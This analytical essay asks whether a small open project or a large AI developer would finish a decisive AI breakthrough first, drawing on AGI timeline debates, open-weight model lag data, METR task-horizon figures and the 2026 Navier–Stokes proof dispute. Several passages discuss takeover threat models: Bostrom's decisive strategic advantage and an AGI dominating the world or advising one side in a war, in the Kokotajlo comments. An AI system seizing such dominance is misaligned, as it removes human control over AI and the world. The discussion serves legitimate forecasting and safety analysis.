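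The warning would be short because of how the new method learns. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, which contains a great deal of knowledge people have already worked out. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the AI can do anything that language models can't. Until then, it would be an obscure research topic with a few enthusiasts. Once it looks clearly relevant to AGI, he guesses that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research over 0 to 2 years. By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models.

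Critics ask why nobody has found the method already, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes grants that such late discoveries are rare, but he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover, he adds, so a simple method could also take a long time to find. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it before a person does, because he expects them to remain research tools, like a search engine or a software library. If he is wrong, large developers have an advantage in the search, since they can run far more of these models than a small team can.

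Another objection is that a crude version would come first. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1* expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If so, someone with a big cluster would use the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before it ran on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. The same increase would turn Byrnes's ten chips into 300 to 3,000, which a large developer already has and a group of volunteers would have to rent. A second commenter added that evolution must have built the brain's algorithm out of many innovations that were each useful on their own, so partial versions of the method would probably be useful too.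 Byrnes replied that crude versions would do nothing that language models can't, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost complete. The second commenter still saw no reason why so little work should be left at that point. Byrnes bases that claim mostly on his reading of how the brain works, and nobody has yet built a brain-like AI to test it.

Even if Byrnes is right, his small team could be ten people inside Google DeepMind rather than a small open project. He does think the work leading up to the breakthrough is open, done by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. He also expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. If one of these researchers publishes the decisive step, all of those groups and every large developer can try to finish.

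The outcome then depends on how much work remains when others take notice. Suppose a project of 15 people has 30 person-years of work left, which will take them two years. A company with 150 equally good researchers could do the same work in about ten weeks if it divided perfectly. The company could spend more than 21 months noticing the project, deciding to compete and learning the method, and still win. If only three person-years are left, the project needs about ten weeks and the company about one, so the company has roughly nine weeks for those other steps. Both cases lie within Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years, so even if his whole argument is correct, we can't tell from it who would finish first.

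## Why there may be no decisive last step

A third view is that AI capabilities usually develop gradually, so it is hard to identify one piece of work that completes them. They also spread quickly, so a leading developer keeps its lead for months rather than years. If so, there may be no decisive last step, and it may not matter much who finishes first, although the arguments for the company and for the small project assume otherwise. The company might still overtake the project, but it would gain much less by doing so.

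Gradual progress also makes *T* hard to measure. If an AI can do 60% of a programmer's tasks one year and 80% the next, the date when it "can program" depends on the standard used. Two developers can each be first by different standards.

### Close followers

In 2020 Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worried that a very large number of people might become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She was extrapolating from machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software from well-funded groups determined to get it. The large organisations also had a reason to keep publishing, because secrecy can make it harder to recruit researchers.

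Later cases fit this picture. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

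Bergal describes small teams following large ones. Here the small project is ahead, and a large developer should find following even easier, because it has more staff and hardware and the project publishes its methods. Whichever finishes first, the other could finish soon afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Bergal that whoever is first may change the situation before the others arrive. A lead of a few months is then enough if the leader can use it to stop the followers or make them irrelevant. Bergal had considered a case where the leader can't do this, in which the first AGI is safe but unable to protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

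In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by Katja Grace (2014), Kokotajlo also defended the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards as an example of a small group with a large advantage. Other commenters objected that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the conquest, and Kokotajlo answered that an AGI would have local help too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. But a rival AI developer may be only a few months from having the same AI, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had no prospect of building their own ships and guns that quickly.

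### One project against the rest of the world

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known argument that the first project could pull far ahead. He calls the point at which an AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement the crossover. He thought the AI would then be more likely to become superintelligent within minutes to a few years than over decades. He expected the delays between rival projects to resemble those between countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which were often several years. If the delay is longer than the rise to superintelligence, the first project finishes before the second reaches the crossover. The first project then has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

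The conclusion depends on how long the rise takes compared with the gap between the projects. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If the rise takes four months, the leader finishes two months before the second project reaches the crossover. If the rise takes ten years, both projects spend nearly all of that time rising together, and the leader is never far ahead.

The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom had not explained how one project could improve its software so much faster than everyone else. Hanson sees "intelligence" as only a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does by combining many specialised parts. A system that is much better at all of these tasks would need better versions of thousands of parts, which is more than one project can produce. The rest of the world is working on the same parts and selling its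 improvements. A project that keeps its own improvements secret stops others from building on them but gives up income it could have used to grow.

Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it alone. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought most software progress came from cheaper hardware.

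Some of Hanson's argument looks wrong now. He thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. The transformer mattered a great deal, and a language model improves at many tasks in a single training run, without anyone writing thousands of separate parts. But his doubts about a single project leaving the world behind have held up better. Several companies now have models of similar ability, built by learning from each other's work as well as by buying hardware.

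In the reading group, Grace pointed out that until the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would do the equivalent of $10 trillion of work a year, still a modest fraction of the world's output. Another commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of such a dominant firm.

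Christiano saw one realistic route to a decisive lead. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to be fast and unexpected by most people, since otherwise competitors would invest in AI research too.

Hanson also made an exception for emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, because an emulation that almost works is of little use. A good test of whether a last step is decisive is how useful the work is without it. A proof with one missing lemma doesn't establish its theorem, so the person who supplies the lemma matters a great deal, but a language model slightly worse than the best one is still almost as useful for many purposes. Byrnes's brain-like AI would resemble an emulation in this respect, because he expects crude versions to do nothing that language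 models can't.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These companies have much less compute than the American leaders, though they are not small open projects. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

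DeepSeek's R1 is the most famous case of a quick follower. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, a lag of 130 days according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a very rough guess of ten times as many for o1.

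But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the first R1 was still 12 points short of OpenAI's model on the paper's own mix of benchmarks. An updated R1 closed that gap only in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview. So DeepSeek took either four months or more than eight to catch up, depending on which tests are used. The paper adds that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Use in such work would be a third standard.

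More recent estimates of the lag are similar. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day since January and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. Using a different index, Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, had matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

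The lag is often longer for particular skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured how well models do cybersecurity work. A British government institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

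All these figures probably understate how far ahead the leaders are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks.

Companies also have their models for some time before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic may have finished the model behind Fable 5 114 days before releasing it. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5. If so, Anthropic had a model that capable about nine and a half months before anyone could download one from Amazon.

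### What a constant lag costs

A lag of a few months sounds small, but its importance depends on how fast the leaders are moving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. If a follower is *L* months behind and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the follower's tasks are shorter by a factor of

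2^(*L*/*D*).

If the follower is six months behind (*L* = 6) and the length of the tasks models can do doubles every 3.6 months (*D* = 3.6), the leader's model can do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower's can. When the leader's model can do 24-hour tasks, the follower's can do tasks of about seven and a half hours. A year later, both can do tasks about ten times as long, or about 240 and 76 hours. The follower is still six months behind, but the difference in task length has grown from about two working days to about four working weeks.

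Suppose the final step of some project consists of 20-hour tasks. A company with the leading model can hand them to agents today, while a group that depends on the follower's model has to wait about five months. The group can avoid the wait if the company sells access to its best model at a price the group can afford.

The factor is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Lag | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 12 months |
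|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times shorter | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made the same kind of calculation from METR's earlier data. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. This implies that the task length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimated that the figure for open models was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months, but METR's newer figure suggests that the leaders have since sped up.

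*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% either way would make the leader's horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times that of a follower six months behind. The horizons were much less certain, but an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between leader and follower.

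It is less certain that the test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark-based estimate for September 2026 was that models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. By Naam's ratios, the companies' own figures come to roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and OpenAI's figure was growing far more slowly than the forecasts. If the length of real work tasks that models can complete doubles only once a year, models six months behind can handle tasks about 1/1.4 as long, and a good team could make up that difference in other ways.

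### Whether being first compounds

If the lag stays constant, the follower eventually gets everything the leader has. A lead is more worrying if it helps the leader extend it. Suppose the follower starts six months behind and the length of the tasks its models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, while the leader uses its better models to halve its own doubling time to 1.8 months. After a year, the leader's models can complete tasks 32 times as long as the follower's can, and the follower needs another 18 months to match that.

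If leads compounded strongly, the lag between open and closed models should have grown over the years, but it has grown little, if at all. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Raschka's figure for December is about three months, though on a different index. Cloutier and colleagues think followers are speeding up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves from one era to the next. But three eras is a small sample, and the halving is not exact. Open models matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months but took six months to match GPT-5.2, compared with eight and a half months in the previous era.

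These measurements are based on past results, so they would be slow to show a change. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368, and nobody knows yet how long open models will take to match that score.

Followers have kept up partly by copying. Epoch AI thinks distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not enough to make up the whole tenfold difference. If the leader keeps its strongest model private, followers must work out what it did from published information and then train their own model. Epoch AI supposes that the training run alone might take three months, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

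The most likely cause of a compounding lead is AI that speeds up AI research, which Epoch AI expects to become important within a few years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't and that keeping them secret will slow those rivals down. Bergal had doubted that companies could keep such secrets for long.

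The newest models are still weak at some of the work that a compounding lead would require. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer whose AI writes code faster but can't choose what to investigate may soon run short of good experiments. Its lead would then grow for a while and level off.

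A compounding lead would also help a company more than a small open project, because the company can keep its result private for months, while a project that publishes at once lets others catch up. The project could keep the last part secret to protect its lead, but then it would no longer be open.

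## Would the company notice in time?

In the timing condition, the delay *n* ends when someone at the company who can assign staff believes that the project is close to something valuable. The company therefore has to hear of the progress and believe that it matters, and hearing of it is usually easier. Google knew of OpenCog in 2008, when it paid students to write code for the project, but nothing suggests that anyone at Google expected it to produce AGI. To compete, the company also has to know what to copy, which affects the catching-up time *c*.

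In September 2026 OpenAI began work on a famous mathematical problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved it. The rumour was wrong and, by OpenAI's account, contained nothing about the method, but OpenAI had a proof within a week.

### An overlooked force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids correctly at a blowup. The official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. C and D require finding a blowup, and the solver may apply a smooth outside force. Mathematicians often also work on the Euler equations, which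 describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

Most experts left the force out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser in Madrid, Diego Córdoba, thought it might offer a way to solve the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force. The prize, however, requires a smooth force.

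The mathematician Terence Tao outlines the method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). The equation can be written as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the fluid's motion and *f* is the force. The method starts with a smooth motion and the smooth force that produces it. It then adds a rapidly varying correction to the motion, chosen so that it needs very little extra force, and repeats this with finer and finer corrections. If each correction to the motion is large enough and each correction to the force is small enough, the motion blows up in the limit while the force stays smooth.

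Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this method about a year before the rumour, with the help of language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force. They also had results for two simpler models of fluids. A week later they had a proof that Lean, the proof checker, accepted, but people could hardly read it. Tao reports that the two called it "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They decided to rewrite it before publishing anything.

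### From rumour to proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on Tuesday 1 September that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. That day they started the model on all the open ones and a few other well-known problems.

The model ran as groups of agents that could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. It also set easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for these equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool,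 to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The company estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* That is more than half of what Goertzel wanted for five years of work on OpenCog.

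Meanwhile the rumour had reached Buckmaster. He says a colleague had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge were working together privately, without their employers, and would publish soon. By his account, the mathematician offered free compute and asked for details so that they could avoid competing. OpenAI had been working on the problem for two days by then. On 6 September it told Buckmaster that it had a proof, and learned that he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

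Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge published what they had. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later. On 20 November the two mathematicians released a blowup result for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, one for the Euler equations, both without any outside force.

| Public | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | A version of Euler | Rough |
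| 7 September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler and two simpler models | Smooth |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes versions C and D, which settles the prize problem as the institute worded it. A blowup without a force is a stronger result, since a force of zero is also smooth. It shows that the fluid can break down through its own motion alone. In September, OpenAI had the stronger Euler result and the only Navier–Stokes result. By late November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had the strongest Navier–Stokes result.

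Counting from 15 August, *n* was 17 days, *d* was less than a day, and *c* and *f* together were about four and a half days. The small *c* and *f* matter most, because OpenAI could have heard the rumour a month later and still finished first if the two mathematicians had needed at least about five weeks more. In early September the mathematicians already had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Nobody knows how long they would have needed for a smooth force, because there was little point in proving the same theorem once OpenAI had published.

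A much earlier rumour might have helped OpenAI less, because the model that found the proof only began training on 28 August.

### The dispute over method and data

When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, he thought "it was a bright red flag". Almost nobody else he knew of was using one, and he did not think a model could arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it tried every version of the problem, and the official wording of two of them includes a force. This is plausible. Experts had left the force out because they thought it didn't matter, but a company that gives its agents all four versions includes the force whether or not it shares that opinion.

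Quanta Magazine reports that both sides relied heavily on public papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Scientific American also credits them with the approach the AI used. A resemblance between the two proofs is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI saw unpublished work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI's best evidence is its Euler proof, which needs no force and so could not have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result in any simple way, but the suspicion was mainly about Navier–Stokes.

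The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before publication. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later it went further, telling the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

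Two months is much less than the year the project had lasted, but it includes 15 August, when the pair made their decisive advance. If the second statement is right, OpenAI's model could at most have learned from drafts that lacked the most valuable idea. Buckmaster has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone. He wants an independent investigation.

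They also disagree about how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he then learned on a call that a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI says its staff chose which problems to pursue, moved agents between them and passed ideas from group to group. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Both can be true, since people can direct a search without understanding the mathematics it produces.

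The angriest part of the dispute was about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked him to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck says he only thought it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because they were discussing whether Buckmaster might rewrite OpenAI's proof as lead author. Bubeck apologised for asking why Buckmaster would "ruin" his career by going public.

### Whose work did OpenAI complete?

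Buckmaster and Alpöge are a poor example of a small open project. They had published neither their results nor their plans, and Alpöge works at one of OpenAI's largest rivals. Bubeck says the two admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. According to Mills, Altman said the rumour was that Anthropic's models had found the solution, and OpenAI wanted to see whether its own models could match them. So OpenAI believed it was responding to another large developer. It might have paid less attention to a rumour that a university professor was pursuing a good idea with a Codex subscription.

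Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa fit better. The two academics worked without AI and published their method as they developed it. By 2023 they had a result that fell short mainly because the force was rough. Other people then used AI to take the remaining step, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice for him and Córdoba to do it themselves.

OpenAI may have completed their work without knowing about them. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) compared archived copies of the Navier–Stokes paper and found that the first one did not cite either of them. Later on 8 September, OpenAI replaced it with a version one page longer. A missing citation does not prove that nobody on the team knew their work, but a team without experts in fluid dynamics could easily have missed it. OpenAI's agents could search a copy of the internet, so they could still have found and used the method.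 In that case, a company could complete a project's breakthrough without anyone there noticing the project, as long as someone chose the same problem.

It is also hard to say how much noticing mattered, because several groups were getting close at once. On the night Buckmaster and Alpöge published, three other researchers, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, released independent work on the Euler equations without a force. They had used a neural network to find a promising candidate for a blowup but had not proved that it was one, as Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. OpenAI might well have tried its new model on the Millennium problems that autumn even without a rumour.

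### Google and the larger language models

Google is the best example of a company that knew of a rival's progress and how to copy it, but did not believe it was worth copying. Its researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017. On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a transformer more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper explained the method, which was mostly to train a much bigger model on more text. Google had the chips and engineers to do the same.

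Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued that neural networks would keep improving as they grew, wrote that year that Google had not done it first because its two AI groups did not believe in scaling as some people at OpenAI did. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical and short-term to spend heavily on such an idea unless it might improve a product like Google Translate. DeepMind thought AGI would require replicating the human brain module by module, and that researchers still had to invent and tune each piece. Anyone who believed this would have seen training one simple network at enormous expense as a waste of money.

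Gwern was an outsider who judged the groups by what they built and published, so this is not direct evidence of what Google's managers thought. Google Brain had also trained a transformer several times the size of GPT-2 in 2019 and concluded that size was important, so at least some of its researchers believed in scaling to a degree. The people who could approve a much larger budget seem not to have shared that belief.

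Their doubts were common at the time. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the GPT-3 paper over the waste of training such a large model for modest gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, after people had tried the model, many researchers said the result had been obvious. Some observers had expected Google and Facebook to respond within months with projects 100 times as large, but nine months after GPT-3 neither had announced anything close.

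By 2022 both of Google's groups had made scaling a priority, but Google still did not offer the public a chatbot built that way. Gwern predicted that year that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. ChatGPT proved this wrong when it came out in November 2022. In notes added in 2025, Gwern calls it a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies, and writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would be. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor, Gemini.

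Thirty months passed between the GPT-3 paper and ChatGPT. A small project that needed 12 months would have had time to finish while Google was deciding what to do. But OpenAI was not a small open project in 2020. It kept GPT-3's weights private and spent millions of dollars on training, more than a group of volunteers could have spent. Google also caught up eventually, and in late 2026 its Gemini models compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

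### How much a company has to believe

Google needed more than two years to respond fully to a published paper, while OpenAI responded to a false rumour in a day. One reason is that OpenAI's attempt was cheap for a company of its size and would be over in days. Suppose that solving a problem is worth *V* to a company and trying costs *C*. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than *C*/*V*. If success is worth $100 million in publicity and the attempt costs $5 million, a 5% chance is enough. If the attempt costs $50 million, the company needs a 50% chance. (These values and the probabilities that follow are invented.)

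A rumour that somebody has solved the problem can easily raise a company's estimate past 5%. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the problem is within reach of its models. Suppose also that it has a 50% chance of hearing the rumour if the problem is within reach, and a 2% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a company that hears the rumour should raise its estimate to about 34%.

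Rumours that someone has made progress on a problem have become more valuable. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that there is no clear boundary between problems that AI can solve and those it can't, partly because AI companies do not disclose their failures. Knowledge of which problems are promising is therefore scarce, and a rumour of progress identifies one. OpenAI could act on such a rumour without knowing any of the pair's methods, since its agents could try many approaches and Lean could check the result.

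Rumours about AGI are much less informative, because people have been announcing for decades that it is close. If the company would hear such a rumour 30% of the time even when the breakthrough was out of reach, its estimate would rise only from 2% to about 3%. The company also has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an unusual design is a step towards AGI, and an attempt might take years and need people who would otherwise be improving its main product. A project like OpenCog, or a small team pursuing the brain-like method that Byrnes expects, could therefore go unbelieved for a long time even if all its code were public. A small project close to a proof, or to anything else that a company can test in a week, can expect much less time before a company believes it.

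### What gives a project away

Public code gives a rival the most to copy, but it may attract little attention. OpenCog published its code for years without starting a race. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa likewise published a full description of a promising method, and most of the field kept using other methods. Agents make it easier to read everything that small groups publish, so a company could now search systematically for neglected work. It would still have to decide which of thousands of unfinished projects deserved a serious attempt.

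A public talk shows what a researcher is interested in, but not necessarily what they are about to finish. In July 2026 Buckmaster gave a public talk on blowups in fluids. The abstract, which the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted in September, describes a different method from the one behind the August results. In the July method, a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and strict bounds on the rounding errors turn the calculation into a proof. Anyone who used the abstract to guess his next result would have expected the wrong method, or at least expected it too early. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the November proof for Navier–Stokes did start from an approximate solution of this general kind.

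When Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI to correct the rumour that this was an Anthropic project, he also confirmed that there was a real result behind the talk. Bubeck says Alpöge also contacted an OpenAI employee that week, and that Alpöge's posts on X made OpenAI think Anthropic was at least partly involved.

A small project that uses a large developer's tools has to trust that developer with unfinished work. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on business customers' data, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. According to Live Science, it is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. A project that does not want to rely on such promises can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, but that model will be several months behind the best. The project may lose more time this way than it would from a leak.

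A secret project also can't recruit volunteers, show funders its progress or let strangers find its mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the open project needed 12 months, and the company noticed after 3 months and finished at month 10. Suppose that in secret the project needs 16 months, because it has fewer helpers, and the company hears a rumour only at month 8. If the company still needs 7 months to decide, catch up and finish, it is done at month 15, before the project. In this example, secrecy saves the project only if it also makes copying harder. If the company needs 4 months to catch up instead of 2, because it has no code to read, it finishes at month 17, a month after the project.

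In the Navier–Stokes case, secrecy did little to slow OpenAI, because it started from the problem itself and from public papers. Secrecy did leave Buckmaster and Alpöge with less control over their own announcement. They could have posted the Lean proof on 22 August and established their priority ten days before OpenAI began, but the paper would have been unreadable. They waited so they could write a better one, then had to publish in a hurry anyway, and Buckmaster described one of the three papers as "AI slop". But an early release would also have shown every AI company that a smooth force worked for the Euler equations. When Tao read the results in September, he thought the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

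The company loses less than the project by keeping quiet, because it doesn't depend on volunteers. So a project may not know it is in a race. Buckmaster at least received a reply that mentioned competing, but a team formalizing a proof about sphere packing lost contact with the company Math, Inc.

Tao fears that mathematicians will respond by no longer sharing promising directions with one another. Secrecy may be sensible for a single group, but it would keep ideas from other small groups as well as from the companies. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their method secret until they had a smooth force, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had nothing to build on.

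## Would it race, buy, help or hold back?

A company that believes a small project is close to something valuable still has to decide how to respond, and *d* in the timing condition is the number of months that decision takes. If the company decides not to compete, *d* is infinite and the project can't lose to it. OpenAI decided in less than a day in September 2026, but the attempt was cheap and a proof about fluids couldn't replace anything OpenAI sold. Many AI breakthroughs, however, would compete with something a large developer already sells.

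### What a company already earns

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention that makes its product cheaper to produce than an outside inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. The monopolist already earns a profit of *P* from the product, so if the invention raises its profit to *P*′, it gains only *P*′ − *P*. If the invention lowers costs far enough, the outside inventor can collect the whole of *P*′.

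Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 80, selling 20 units and earning 400. If an invention lowers the cost to 10, the monopolist charges 55, sells 45 units and earns 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An outside inventor would gain all 2,025. If the invention lowers the cost only to 50, the monopolist gains 225 and the outside inventor 400. The monopolist's gain is 80% of the outsider's for the big invention, but only 56% for the small one.

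Arrow proved that this holds generally. The difference between the two gains is never more than the old profit, and it matters proportionally less as the invention gets bigger. A company that earns $10 billion a year and thinks AGI would bring in $1 trillion a year has little reason to hold back to protect the $10 billion. It has more reason to hold back on a slightly better chatbot, which may earn hardly more than the one it replaces. Even then, the company may still want to develop it if it can sell both, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse for new products.

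Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its industry. He regarded a company with a temporary lead that newcomers could challenge as closer to a competitive firm. AI developers are more like that company than like the monopolist. If a small project is about to release something better, the developer will lose its old profit whether or not it invests, so it has to compare the profit from winning with the profit from losing, instead of comparing the new product with the old one.

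### Paying to keep a newcomer out

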